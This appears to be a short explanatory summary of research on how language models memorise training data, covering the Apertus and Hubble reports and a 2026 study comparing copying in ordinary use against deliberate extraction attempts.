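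A model can see a passage many times without learning to reproduce it. *Apertus* (2025) reports on models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained with a modified loss that ignores some of the tokens in each passage. Neither model reproduced inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures. The report also suggests that passages seen earlier in training left a stronger trace than those seen later. *Hubble* reports the opposite, so the effect of timing is not settled.

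Most studies measure how much training data a model can reproduce, rather than how much it reproduces in ordinary use. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared the two for three open models by searching their entire training data for matches. When the models continued ordinary sentences, at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were exact copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 14 to 52 when the researchers deliberately tried to elicit training text. In three of four comparisons, the models copied about as much or more without a prompt as they did under these deliberate attempts, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. The models had not had the further training that chat assistants receive, so rates for chat assistants may differ.

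Whether memorised text helps a language model with anything else depends on what the model has stored. In the *Hubble* experiments, a single copy of a test question in the training data raised accuracy on that question in several benchmarks. But the models mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmark, and on one benchmark they did worse. After many exposures to each biography, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on varied wordings was better at recalling a person's details from the name alone than one trained on exact copies. Varied wording seems to help a model store the facts in a usable form, rather than just the sentences.
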